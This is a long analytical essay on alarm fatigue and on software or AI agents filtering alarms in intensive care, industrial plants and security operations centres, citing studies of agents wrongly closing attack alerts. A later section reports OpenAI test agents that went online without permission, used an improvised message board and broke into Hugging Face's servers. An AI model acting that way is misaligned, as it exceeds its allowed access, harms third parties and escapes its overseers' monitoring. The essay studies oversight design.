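In 2013, the University of California, San Francisco recorded every alarm from the monitors in its 77 adult intensive care beds for 31 days. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 2.56 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That came to 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every 8 minutes at each bed.

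Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be life-threatening, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Alarm counts vary with the devices and alarms included. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites an average of about 820 device alarms per adult intensive care patient per day, and as many as 1,503. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues say in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms need action.

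Some of the noise in San Francisco came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer had set the monitors to show a silent text message for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can persist for long periods. The hospital had changed that message to a beep and made five other silent messages audible. Drew and colleagues list persistent atrial fibrillation among the causes of excessive alarms, and recommend sounding an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops, which a hospital can arrange without AI.

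### What alarm fatigue does on a ward

In 2010, a patient at an American hospital died after several low heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. A federal investigation, quoted by Drew and colleagues, concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites this count and adds that the true number may be up to ten times higher. The count covers alarm-related harm in general, so it doesn't show how much of that harm alarm fatigue caused.

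Direct evidence on whether alarms that need no action slow nurses down is mixed. Observers who followed 36 nurses on children's wards found that response times rose with the number of such alarms in the previous two hours. A later video study by Bonafide and colleagues found no such effect, according to *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (Bortz, 2017). In that study, nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond, and fewer than 1% of the alarms needed action (AHRQ PSNet, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, 2017).

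The nurses in the video study seem to have been doing their own triage. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses quickly and intuitively judge which alarms could signal a threat to life. If so, forbidding machines to filter alarms would leave the filtering to a nurse who may be in another room and has only the sound to go on.

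Nobody has shown that reducing the number of alarms would cure the problem. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that a validated questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue had only recently become available, and that no trial had yet used it to test a remedy. Strong evidence shows that wards have too many alarms, but the evidence that reducing their number makes patients safer is much weaker.

### What a 19-second delay would save

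The simplest filter is a short wait. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) describes a study by Görges and colleagues in which an observer spent about nine hours a day, on 24 days, in the room of a patient on a ventilator. The observer logged 1,214 alarms from 22 patients. Staff acted on 23% of the alarms within five minutes. Nobody came in response to 36% ("ineffective" alarms). For the other 41% ("ignored" alarms), somebody was present but took no action, or silenced the alarm from the nursing station.

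Half the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. From the recorded durations, Görges and colleagues calculated that a 14-second delay before an alarm sounded would have removed 51% of the ineffective and ignored alarms. A 19-second delay would have removed 67%, reducing the number from 934 to about 308. If the monitor could also recognise routine care such as washing and repositioning, the number would have fallen to 274, so the delay alone would have accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

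The researchers didn't test the delay on patients. Every alarm that still sounded would come 19 seconds later. That matters little if the nurse takes 10 minutes to respond, but it is about a quarter of the 1.2 minutes that nurses in the video study took to respond to a lethal rhythm. Pierson suggests a delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart (asystole) or stopped breathing (apnoea) still sounded immediately.

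A delay would also silence some useful alarms. Of the roughly 546 alarms that lasted less than 15 seconds, the 14-second delay would have removed about 476 that were ineffective or ignored. This suggests that staff acted on the other 70 or so, a quarter of all the alarms they acted on. Some of these would have sounded anyway, because the problem would have continued until somebody fixed it, but others would have stayed silent. The delay would also silence the alarms of a patient whose oxygen level repeatedly fell for 15 seconds at a time.

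An unanswered alarm doesn't always mean that the patient was safe, because the categories describe what staff did rather than what patients needed. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that a 10-second delay might remove 55% of alarms for slow heart rate but only 11% of those for low blood pressure. It calls these figures hypothetical maximums because the data can't show which patients would have got worse.

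Results from other settings suggest that fixed filters can greatly reduce the number of alerts. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. For patients at home, *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026) found that removing faulty readings and applying preset limits on severity and duration cut alerts from a median of 74 per patient per day to 5. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns that having fewer alerts isn't enough if important signals arrive late.

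### Software that judges each alarm

A timer can't tell a slipped sensor from a failing heart if each sets off an alarm that lasts a minute. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), which proposes a group of AI agents to suppress false alerts in remote monitoring, notes that alerts often arise from a combination of movement, a displaced probe and the patient's condition. Software that examines several signals together might separate these causes.

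AI doesn't yet reliably separate false alarms from real ones. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, tested a model on 498 recorded intensive care alarms. The model correctly dismissed 288 of 340 false alarms, but it also dismissed 65 of 158 real ones. Ramachandran considers the model insufficient for use on its own. It was more than 80% confident in 85 of its 117 errors, so referring only uncertain cases to a nurse would leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

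*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes a more careful design, in which software keeps an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, suppresses it, or defers it for review. People first decide what share of the suppressed alarms may be real, for example 5%. The researchers then test possible cutoffs on past alarms that experts have labelled, and accept a cutoff only if they can be 95% confident that it stays within that limit.

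The statistics have to allow for the number of cutoffs tested, since one of many may pass by luck. When the researchers skipped this precaution and took the most aggressive cutoff that met the 5% budget on past alarms, that cutoff exceeded the budget on new alarms in two-thirds of runs. However, the precaution makes the standard harder to meet. With 885 combinations of settings to choose from, and a separate set of alarms for the final check, only 1 of 15 runs met it. Narrowing the choice beforehand raised that to 8.

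On the benchmark's official test set, the worst of three runs silenced 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 real ones. This is much better than Ramachandran's result, though the two models were tested on different sets of alarms. The share of real alarms silenced can exceed the budget, however. In the larger set of tests, the software silenced 2.4% of real alarms with a 5% budget but 16% with a 10% budget, because it suppressed many more alarms overall.

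Under the cost-loss rule, staff should silence an alarm with a 5% chance of being real only if a missed case does less harm than 20 unnecessary checks. Few clinicians would accept that trade-off for a heart rhythm that can kill, even though most episodes in San Francisco ended without treatment.

The budget also holds only on average. When the monitor had no usable pulse signal, 16 of the 213 alarms the software silenced were real (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all signals were present. A hospital could forbid the software to silence any alarm without a pulse signal. Syed and Yasaei say this would have little downside, but that whether to do it is a policy decision rather than a statistical one. They worked only with recorded alarms and have not validated the system for bedside use.

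Clinics already routinely use a related kind of filter for implanted heart monitors, which record a patient's rhythm for up to three years and send alerts to the clinic. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) covers 445 patients at four Scottish hospitals, where software from the manufacturer Medtronic hides alerts that it classifies as false. It hid 1,007 of 3,516 alerts, or 29%. Fixed rules are meant to let certain alerts through however the software classifies them, including alerts that coincide with symptoms and alerts for episodes of atrial fibrillation longer than an hour.

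The study didn't examine what happened to patients, so it can't show whether any hidden alert was real. It also reports 12 months of data after the software's launch in late May 2025, although it was published in April 2026, before 12 months had passed. Alerts reaching staff fell by 1,752, but the software accounted for only 1,007 of these, so something else must explain the rest. About 31 people, 7% of patients, generated more than 90% of alerts. Adjusting their devices might have removed many of those alerts without having a model judge each one.

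*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (2025) describes the same kind of filtering in the United States, where clinicians don't see episodes that the software marks as false. For intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026) finds little prospective evidence that AI monitoring reduces illness or deaths.

### What the standards permit

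IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, doesn't require every alarm condition to make a sound. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite its definition of an actionable alarm. Staff should respond to such an alarm within a time that depends on its priority, to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. Manufacturers assign high, medium or low priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and they may build in delays if the instructions disclose them. Staff may pause an alarm's sound or turn it off, but the equipment has to show that they have.

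The standard also recognises "intelligent" alarm systems, which make logical decisions without an operator. Such a system might suppress an alarm because a related, higher-priority one has just sounded, so the standard doesn't forbid machines from judging individual alarms. Hospitals have to add their own controls. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* explains that the Joint Commission requires them to have policies on alarm settings, disabling alarms and changing alarm limits.

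Industrial plants follow ISA-18.2, an American standard first published in 2009, or IEC 62682, its international counterpart from 2014. Under both, an alarm has to call for a timely response from the operator. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal belongs in a log. The standards describe a process for deciding what operators hear:

1. For each proposed alarm, a team records the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the action the operator should take and the time available.
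2. The team assigns a priority based on the consequence and the time. A common target is about 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low, so that "high" keeps its meaning.
3. Engineers add a short delay, or a margin around the limit, so that a reading hovering at the threshold doesn't trigger the alarm repeatedly. They may also suppress an alarm in a known state, such as a low-flow alarm while a pump is deliberately off.
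4. During a shift, an operator can temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, which the standards call shelving. The system lists every shelved alarm and restores each one when its time limit expires.
5. Anyone who wants a permanent change has to get it reviewed, approved and recorded.

Under ISA-18.2's guidance, about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes is acceptable, and more than 10 in that time is a flood. At the San Francisco rate, a nurse with two intensive care patients would hear about 2.6 alarms every 10 minutes all day, more than twice the acceptable rate for a plant operator.

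Plants also limit how much they rely on a person's response. An alarm can count as protection in a safety assessment only if the operator has time to respond, even after any delay that a filter adds. Companies commonly require at least 10 minutes, or longer if someone has to go out to the equipment, and assume the response will fail at least one time in ten. If operators wouldn't have enough time, engineers install an automatic shutdown instead.

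### Three alarm failures

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, an explosion injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that liquid had been flowing into a vessel with a closed outlet, while the control system showed the outlet valve as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, 275 alarms reached two operators, one every 2.4 seconds. The rate per operator was more than 12 times the threshold for an alarm flood in the later ISA-18.2 standard. The investigators criticised the number of alarms, their poor prioritisation and displays that didn't help operators understand what was happening.

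At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working, and the control room received no warning. Three major power lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41 after touching trees. The US-Canada task force that investigated found that operators discounted telephone calls about trouble on the grid because their own system showed no alarms. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers but didn't make sure the operators knew that the alarms were down. Soon after 16:05 the power failures spread, and about 50 million people lost power. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout.

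On 20 April 2010, gas from a well reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig's general alarm, which warned everyone on board, was set to "inhibited", so gas detectors still triggered warnings on the bridge, but the general alarm sounded only if someone there activated it. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, told the official inquiry that managers hadn't wanted false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, responded that the crew could sound the alarm by hand. The crew did so only after the first explosion. An automatic alarm might have given people slightly more warning, but it couldn't have stopped the blowout.

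| | Milford Haven | 2003 blackout | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff received | Far more alarms than they could read | No alarms, though lines were failing | Warnings on the bridge, but no general alarm |
| Who or what held alarms back | Nobody | A software fault | A setting that people had chosen |
| What could have helped | Fewer alarms, with priorities set beforehand | An independent check that alarms still worked | A time limit and regular review of the setting |

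No AI agent was involved in these failures, so the strict rule would have prevented none of them. Milford Haven supports the case for filtering and ranking. The blackout shows the danger of depending on a filter with no sign that it is still working. When an agent wrongly holds back an alarm, operators also see no alarm, even though the agent is running normally. A test signal sent through the system every few minutes would reveal a crash, but not that misjudgement.

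Deepwater Horizon is the hardest case for relying on rules set in advance. People chose to inhibit the general alarm to prevent false alarms, which is also why hospitals delay theirs. The rule kept a person in control, but the bridge crew had to interpret a burst of gas warnings and decide whether to wake everyone, with perhaps only a few minutes before the explosion.

### Where an advance rule ends and an agent's judgement begins

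A rule set in advance is predictable. Any nurse can see that a 19-second delay means no alarm will sound for an 18-second drop in oxygen, and can object if a patient is too fragile for that. The same reading also produces the same response every night until somebody changes the rule. The rule may still be bad, but its predictability makes the problem easier to find and correct.

Syed and Yasaei's software is harder to classify. In one sense it is an advance rule, because people set its error budget, test it and fix its cutoff before use. Its error rate may be better known than that of many handwritten rules. But a nurse can't predict which alarms it will silence, and the researchers found its higher error rate without a pulse signal only when they looked at those alarms separately. For alarms that could mean death within minutes, it is safer to treat such software as an agent making individual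 judgements. Written exceptions like the bypass rules in Scotland limit the errors it can make, and may be enough where an alert can wait for a clinic to review it.

An agent's judgement is most useful in situations nobody foresaw. Engineers can write a rule for a pump that is deliberately off, but they can't write one for every combination of faults that a lightning strike might cause. In the alarm flood at Milford Haven, an agent could have marked the filling vessel as urgent and left every other alarm available, as the weaker rule allows. If the agent had recognised the danger, this would have helped the operators more than a ban on ranking.

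People can also let an agent use its judgement within limits they set in advance. *From alarm fatigue to intelligent intervention* (Partovi, 2026) describes how the agent that Philips imagines might notice that an oxygen probe has slipped off a patient's finger and ask her to adjust it. It would tell the nurse only if the reading didn't recover or the risk looked higher. A hospital could allow the agent to ask the patient first, but require the alarm to sound if the reading is still low after a fixed number of seconds, whatever the agent has concluded. Often the nurse wouldn't need to disturb the patient, and would know the longest delay the agent could cause.

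The AI could also propose alarm rules without acting on the alarms itself. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes a research project called INALO, in which AI would use a patient's records and past alarms to suggest that patient's alarm thresholds. Suppose it proposes that one patient's oxygen alarm sound at 88% instead of 90% until morning. If a clinician understands the proposal, has the authority to reject it, and approves it, it becomes a rule set in advance that staff can see and that expires.

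Approval has to involve a real check. If an AI proposed 10 changes a day for each of 20 patients, staff would have 200 to review. At 3 minutes each, that would take 10 hours, and they would probably start approving changes without reading them. The AI would then in effect be setting the thresholds, even though the record would show that a clinician approved each one. A request to silence an alarm that is already sounding is also a judgement about one case, even if the software presents it as a temporary rule.

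A useful proposal would show which past alarms the change would have silenced, including any that led to treatment. If it would have removed 40 alarms last week and staff had acted on 2 of them, the reviewer could look at those 2 before deciding. This review has to happen when the ward or plant is quiet, because nobody could have done it at Milford Haven while a new alarm was arriving every 2.4 seconds.

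## Security alerts closed by language-model agents

Security teams, like intensive care nurses, face too many alarms, and vendors now sell them AI agents that investigate alerts from start to finish. The alerts come from software that monitors a company's logs for suspicious patterns. In first-level triage, someone opens each alert, looks at what else was happening on the network, and either closes the alert or passes it to a more senior analyst. A closed alert may never be reviewed again. An agent that can close alerts is therefore filtering them, which both the strict rule and the weaker rule forbid.

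Some kind of filter on security alerts is hard to avoid. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01% of them from true attacks. At 5 minutes each, checking 24,000 alerts would take 2,000 hours, a full eight-hour shift for 250 people, to find the two or three that came from true attacks.

### Five designs that closed attack alerts

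Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested how well agents decide which security alerts to close. (A SOC is a security operations centre.) They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through ordinary monitoring software and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity. The agent received one alert at a time, could search the surrounding records, and had to close the alert or pass it on.

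Researchers compared five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest made up to three searches and then decided. It missed 91 of the attack alerts (40.4%), and its published scores imply that it escalated only one harmless alert. The other four used more computing but did worse, and the worst missed 70.2% of the attack alerts. Of these four, one used each result to guide its next search, one ran three investigations and took a majority vote, and two reviewed their own decisions.

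In transcripts of the investigations, agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless, which explains some of these misses. A search can also come up empty because the agent searched in the wrong place. The design that kept searching closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found something. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) came from the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so finding no records was practically no evidence that an alert was harmless.

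However, empty searches account for only about a third of the 602 misses. In the rest, the agent found records and still made the wrong decision.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. One design changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. At least 57 of those 79 concerned harmless alerts that it now passed on, which wastes an analyst's time but does not hide an attack. The other self-reviewing design corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong, and its errors were more dangerous because the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Both designs reviewed each decision in the same context that had produced it, and the first usually changed decisions without finding any new records.

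None of the five designs required the agent to investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before passing it on. Closing ought to require more evidence, since nobody is likely to discover a wrongly closed alert. In four of the designs, the agent had found fewer records before closing an alert than before passing one on.

### A redesign, and a fixed rule that would have beaten it

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that addresses these faults. One agent searches the records and proposes a decision. A second agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, challenges the proposal, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence.

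The redesign missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and passed on 18.4% of all alerts. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before passing one on.

The second and third agents probably had little to do with the fall in missed attacks. The third agent overturned 31 of the first agent's proposals, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the first agent had proposed to pass on. It never caught an attack that the first agent had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone and the full system each missed 4. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the first agent investigates. Tsegai and colleagues had also used 170 other alerts from the same recording to adjust the system's instructions, which may have helped.

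The choice of model matters at least as much as the system's design. When the researchers ran the full system on five openly available models, it missed anywhere from none to 49 of the 54 attack alerts, depending on the model. A security team that changed the model without repeating the test could lose nearly all of the benefit.

The researchers also list which detection rule produced each alert. Two rules, both triggered by errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A team that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts without any AI.

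| Method | Attack alerts missed | Share of all alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest of the five designs | 91 (40.4%) | 10.8% |
| Pass on an alert if any of the five designs would | 26 (11.6%) | 27.4% |
| Redesign | 7 (3.1%) | 18.4% |
| Pass on alerts from the two web-server rules | 5 (2.2%) | 17.6% |

Nobody could have known beforehand to choose those two rules. On another network, most web errors might come from broken links, and the next attacker might not target the website at all. But the comparison shows how narrow the test was, since nearly all the attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for weaknesses. Of the other five, three came from a scan for other services and two from the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine. The redesign caught one of these five.

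A second recording contained a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. On this recording, the redesign missed only 1 of 20 attack alerts, but with so few alerts the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%.

If the redesign's error rates held at the security centre with 24,000 alerts a day, it would send analysts about 280 harmless alerts a day, enough work for three people instead of 250. It would also close an alert from a real attack about once every two weeks. The workload estimate may be too low, because 27% of the centre's alerts came from attempted attacks that failed. The test rewards an agent for sending website scans to analysts, and an agent that also sent them every failed attempt would add about 6,500 alerts a day.

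### Lost alerts and lost attacks

Counting missed alerts can overstate the harm, because one attack may set off dozens of alerts. The simplest of the five designs escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one stage of the website scan, so an analyst would still have learned of the scan. The greater danger is an attack that sets off only one or two alerts, all of which the agent closes.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts attacks instead. Canale simulated a company with 200 staff, using public descriptions of Google's systems. Conventional software combined signals from many logs into alerts, and a language model decided which to close.

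In one two-day run, the conventional software had detected 39 attacks. Two of Google's Gemini models each removed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about 3. But the smaller model left 17 of the attacks (44%) with no alert, and the larger one left 12 (31%).

Canale then used a fixed policy to decide which alerts the model could close. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a high risk score went straight to analysts. The model could close the rest only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. Over three runs, the conventional software detected 127 attacks. The policy sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's output, and the larger Gemini model dismissed none of the other 25. False alarms fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8.

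A model that loses none of 25 attacks could still have a true loss rate of up to 12%, according to the rule of three, which gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound. In three new runs, the model lost four attacks.

Even in the runs where it erased nothing, the model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. No attack disappeared, because each had at least one other alert. The conventional software had spread the evidence of each attack across every account and machine the attack touched. Such duplication protects against an agent's mistakes, but many emergencies don't have it. For example, a patient who stops breathing may set off only one alarm.

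The system's conventional software detected 88% of attacks of the kinds Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other kinds. It missed 82 of the 209 attacks in the first three runs, and the model couldn't catch them because it received only the alerts that the software raised. Limiting which alerts an agent may close doesn't help with dangers that never produce an alert.

These results come from one researcher's simulation, which had unusually complete logs and far more attacks than a real company of that size would face, so the exact rates may not carry over to real networks. Comparing a model with and without a policy in front of it is more informative, although the conventional software also improved between the two tests. On one run, the same Gemini model kept 37% of all attacks behind the simpler software and 67% behind the better version.

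### Who sets the limits

Training can set an agent's threshold for closing alerts without anyone choosing it. Canale trained a small model with a system of points that looked reasonable:

| | Model closes the alert | Model passes it on for review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | +1 | 0 |
| Attack | −1 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns an average of (1 − p) − p, and passing it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever

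1 − 2p > 0.5p, which is the same as p < 0.4.

The points used in training favoured closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, although the cost-loss rule in the earlier example allowed this only when the chance was below 1 in 10,000. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from kinds of attack it hadn't seen before this training, and between 43% and 86% after it, depending on the run. Canale suspects that the points caused the increase but couldn't test this directly. Making the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack five times as large gave mixed results.

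The model also gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so requiring high confidence before it closed an alert would have blocked nothing. Attackers may also try to trick a model into closing alerts. Both are reasons to base the limits on things the model doesn't control, such as the type of alert or a risk score from separate software.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model only gives advice. Fixed rules set each alert's severity and select the response, and an administrator approves responses to medium-risk alerts. In a laboratory test on ten invented cases, each repeated three times, the rules and a prepared set of notes passed every automatic check in all 30 attempts. With the model added, 18 of the 30 attempts passed every check, and each alert took 38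 seconds longer. The model was very small and the rules already covered every case, so the test can't show whether advice would help with an unfamiliar alert.

The case for automation is better for stopping attacks than for closing alerts, which is a separate power. In Canale's simulation, automatic responses based on the model's verdict contained 17 attacks, at a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, 32 attacks were contained, but the median was 28.7 minutes and reviews rose from 6 a day to 76. Human review therefore stops nearly twice as many attacks when the harm takes hours, but most of its responses would come too late if an intruder needed only 15 minutes to copy a database.

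A company could combine the two by letting software isolate a machine immediately while the alert stays open for a person. In the simulation, 2 of the software's 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity, but staff would quickly notice that a machine had gone offline and could reconnect it. Canale recommends automatic action only in a narrow set of cases where the system is confident and a mistake would do little damage.

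### Alerts from real companies

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used alerts from a large company's security centre and treated the analysts' decisions as the correct answers. For each of four types of alert, they had software repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions, and kept only versions that missed none of the threats among 100 past alerts. If no version had managed this, people would have kept handling that type.

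They then tested the agent on 150 later alerts of each type. It missed no threats in three of the types but missed about 19% of them in the fourth, which involved suspicious programs running on company machines. The agent had caught all 40 threats among the past alerts of that type, which would normally suggest a miss rate below 7.5%. But its instructions had been selected because they caught those same 40 threats, so the miss rate had to be measured on new alerts.

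Each of the three clean results has a serious limitation. One is based on only five threats. In the other two, the agent was so cautious that it closed only 34% and 47% of the harmless alerts, so analysts would still have had to read most of them.

Chen and colleagues propose that people check a sample of the alerts a deployed agent has closed, and revise its instructions as soon as they find a missed threat. By the time they find one, an intruder may have been inside the network for days. Their test used recorded alerts, so it doesn't show how well the sampling would work in practice.

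Some results are more favourable to agents. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks (2.9%) and correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The paper cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks when they are short of time. If the figures are comparable, these analysts miss at least three times as many attacks as the agent, and a rule that leaves every decision to them would cause more missed attacks than it prevents. But the analysts' figures come from different cases. A fair comparison would give the agent and the analysts the same alerts, with the analysts working at their normal pace in the middle of a shift.

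*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of agents on alert records from working security centres. If any of the group's specialised checks finds a reason for concern, the alert goes to a person. Combining the five designs in Tsegai and colleagues' study in this way would have cut the misses from 91 to 26. The group took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 28 seconds for a single model without tools. The extra two minutes matter only if people cannot see the alert until the agents finish.

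Wei and colleagues also cite AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past actions and closes harmless alerts by itself, as an example of automation that reduces work while missing few threats. However, the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns of "suppression drift" when teams use the outcomes of old alerts to adjust later filters. If the agent wrongly closes an alert and nobody notices, the alert is recorded as harmless, and the next version learns to close more like it.

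Filters written by people can also drift. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes how analysts narrow detection rules to get rid of false alarms, and how these exclusions accumulate and persist. An exclusion at least stays in the rule, where someone can read it and remove it. Industrial plants also make temporary alarm suppressions expire, and a security team could do the same with its exclusions.

### Nine days to connect an alarm to a break-in

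In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier warnings, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the later dates.

| Date | What people saw or learned |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
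| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the test could continue |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI's staff found evidence linking its agents to the incident at Hugging Face |

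OpenAI therefore took about nine days from the start of the break-in, and four days from Hugging Face's announcement, to discover that its own agents might be responsible. On 17 July it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July led to the discovery within about a day, but it concerned activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody knew of any connection with Hugging Face.

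These dates come mainly from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what happened. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out both the June alert and the discovery.

A ban on filtering would not have changed the response to the June alert, because people saw the alert two weeks before the break-in and judged that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Important alerts are easy to pick out in hindsight, as they were with the two web-server rules. But someone had seen agents misusing the same message board a month earlier, and even the strict rule would let an agent attach that observation to the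 June alert for the on-call staff to read.

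## Experiments in which people and an agent share triage decisions

A security agent either closes an alert or passes it on, but people and agents can divide triage more finely. The agent can advise on every case, decide some cases itself, or follow instructions a person gave beforehand. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Delft University of Technology have tested these arrangements in simulations and tried to measure how much control the person keeps.

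### Three ways to share sixteen patients

In November 2020, seven health professionals each played a doctor at a simulated hospital during a pandemic. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked them to send each of 16 patients home, to a ward or to intensive care. The hospital had too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The professionals first worked alone, then worked with an agent in three different designs, sorting 16 patients each time:

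| Design | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends care for each patient and estimates the chances of survival | Decides on every patient |
| Shared | Keeps the straightforward patients and hands over the morally difficult ones | Decides on those, and can reassign any patient |
| Autonomous | Decides on every patient | States priorities beforehand, then watches without being able to intervene |

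Five of the seven professionals ranked the advice design first because they felt fully in control. They found it strenuous but felt responsible for every patient. When the advice matched their own opinion, they took it as confirmation, and when it didn't, many changed their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the agent recommended whatever ten non-experts had most often chosen for that patient, and those ten had sorted the patients as if beds were unlimited. The professionals therefore felt most in control in a design where laypeople's opinions could change their decisions without their knowing it.

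The shared design felt faster, and one professional deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner. But most struggled to keep an overview. If the agent gave one of its patients the last intensive care bed, the professional could no longer send her next patient to intensive care, so she felt she had to watch the agent's patients as well as her own. This took up much of the time that sharing was supposed to save. Some trusted the agent and left its patients alone without reading its explanations.

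All seven professionals were uncomfortable with the autonomous design. Six ranked it last, and the seventh would accept it only if they could overrule the agent. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. The professionals felt least responsible under this design, and none felt that stating priorities beforehand had given them control.

This is some evidence against the view that people can control an agent by setting its limits in advance, but it reflects only how seven people felt. They always used the autonomous design last, so tiredness or practice may have affected their opinions. One of them never tried the shared design because of a technical fault.

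### Turning control into numbers

In February 2021 the same group ran a larger experiment with a similar simulation, this time with 21 people who had no medical background. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) report it in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Participants worked alone first, then used the three designs in random order. The researchers measured control in three ways:

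- Participants rated how much control they had felt, and said how content they were with some of the decisions.
- An experienced ambulance nurse judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines for triage.
- Software checked whether decisions matched the priorities that the participant had stated about patients' age, gender, marital status and profession.

Compliance with the guidelines was better with an advising agent than when people worked alone, and it was best in the shared design. More patients also survived in both of these designs than when people worked alone. With the autonomous agent, neither compliance nor survival differed significantly from when people worked alone.

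According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control in the advice and shared designs. But their own ratings of control didn't differ significantly between designs, so the claim depends on compliance with the guidelines. Compliance doesn't separate the human's contribution from the agent's, so an agent that followed the guidelines perfectly with no human involved would get full marks for human control. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that compliance is a weak measure. The nurse also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free, so a participant who sensibly saved a bed for a sicker patient could lose marks.

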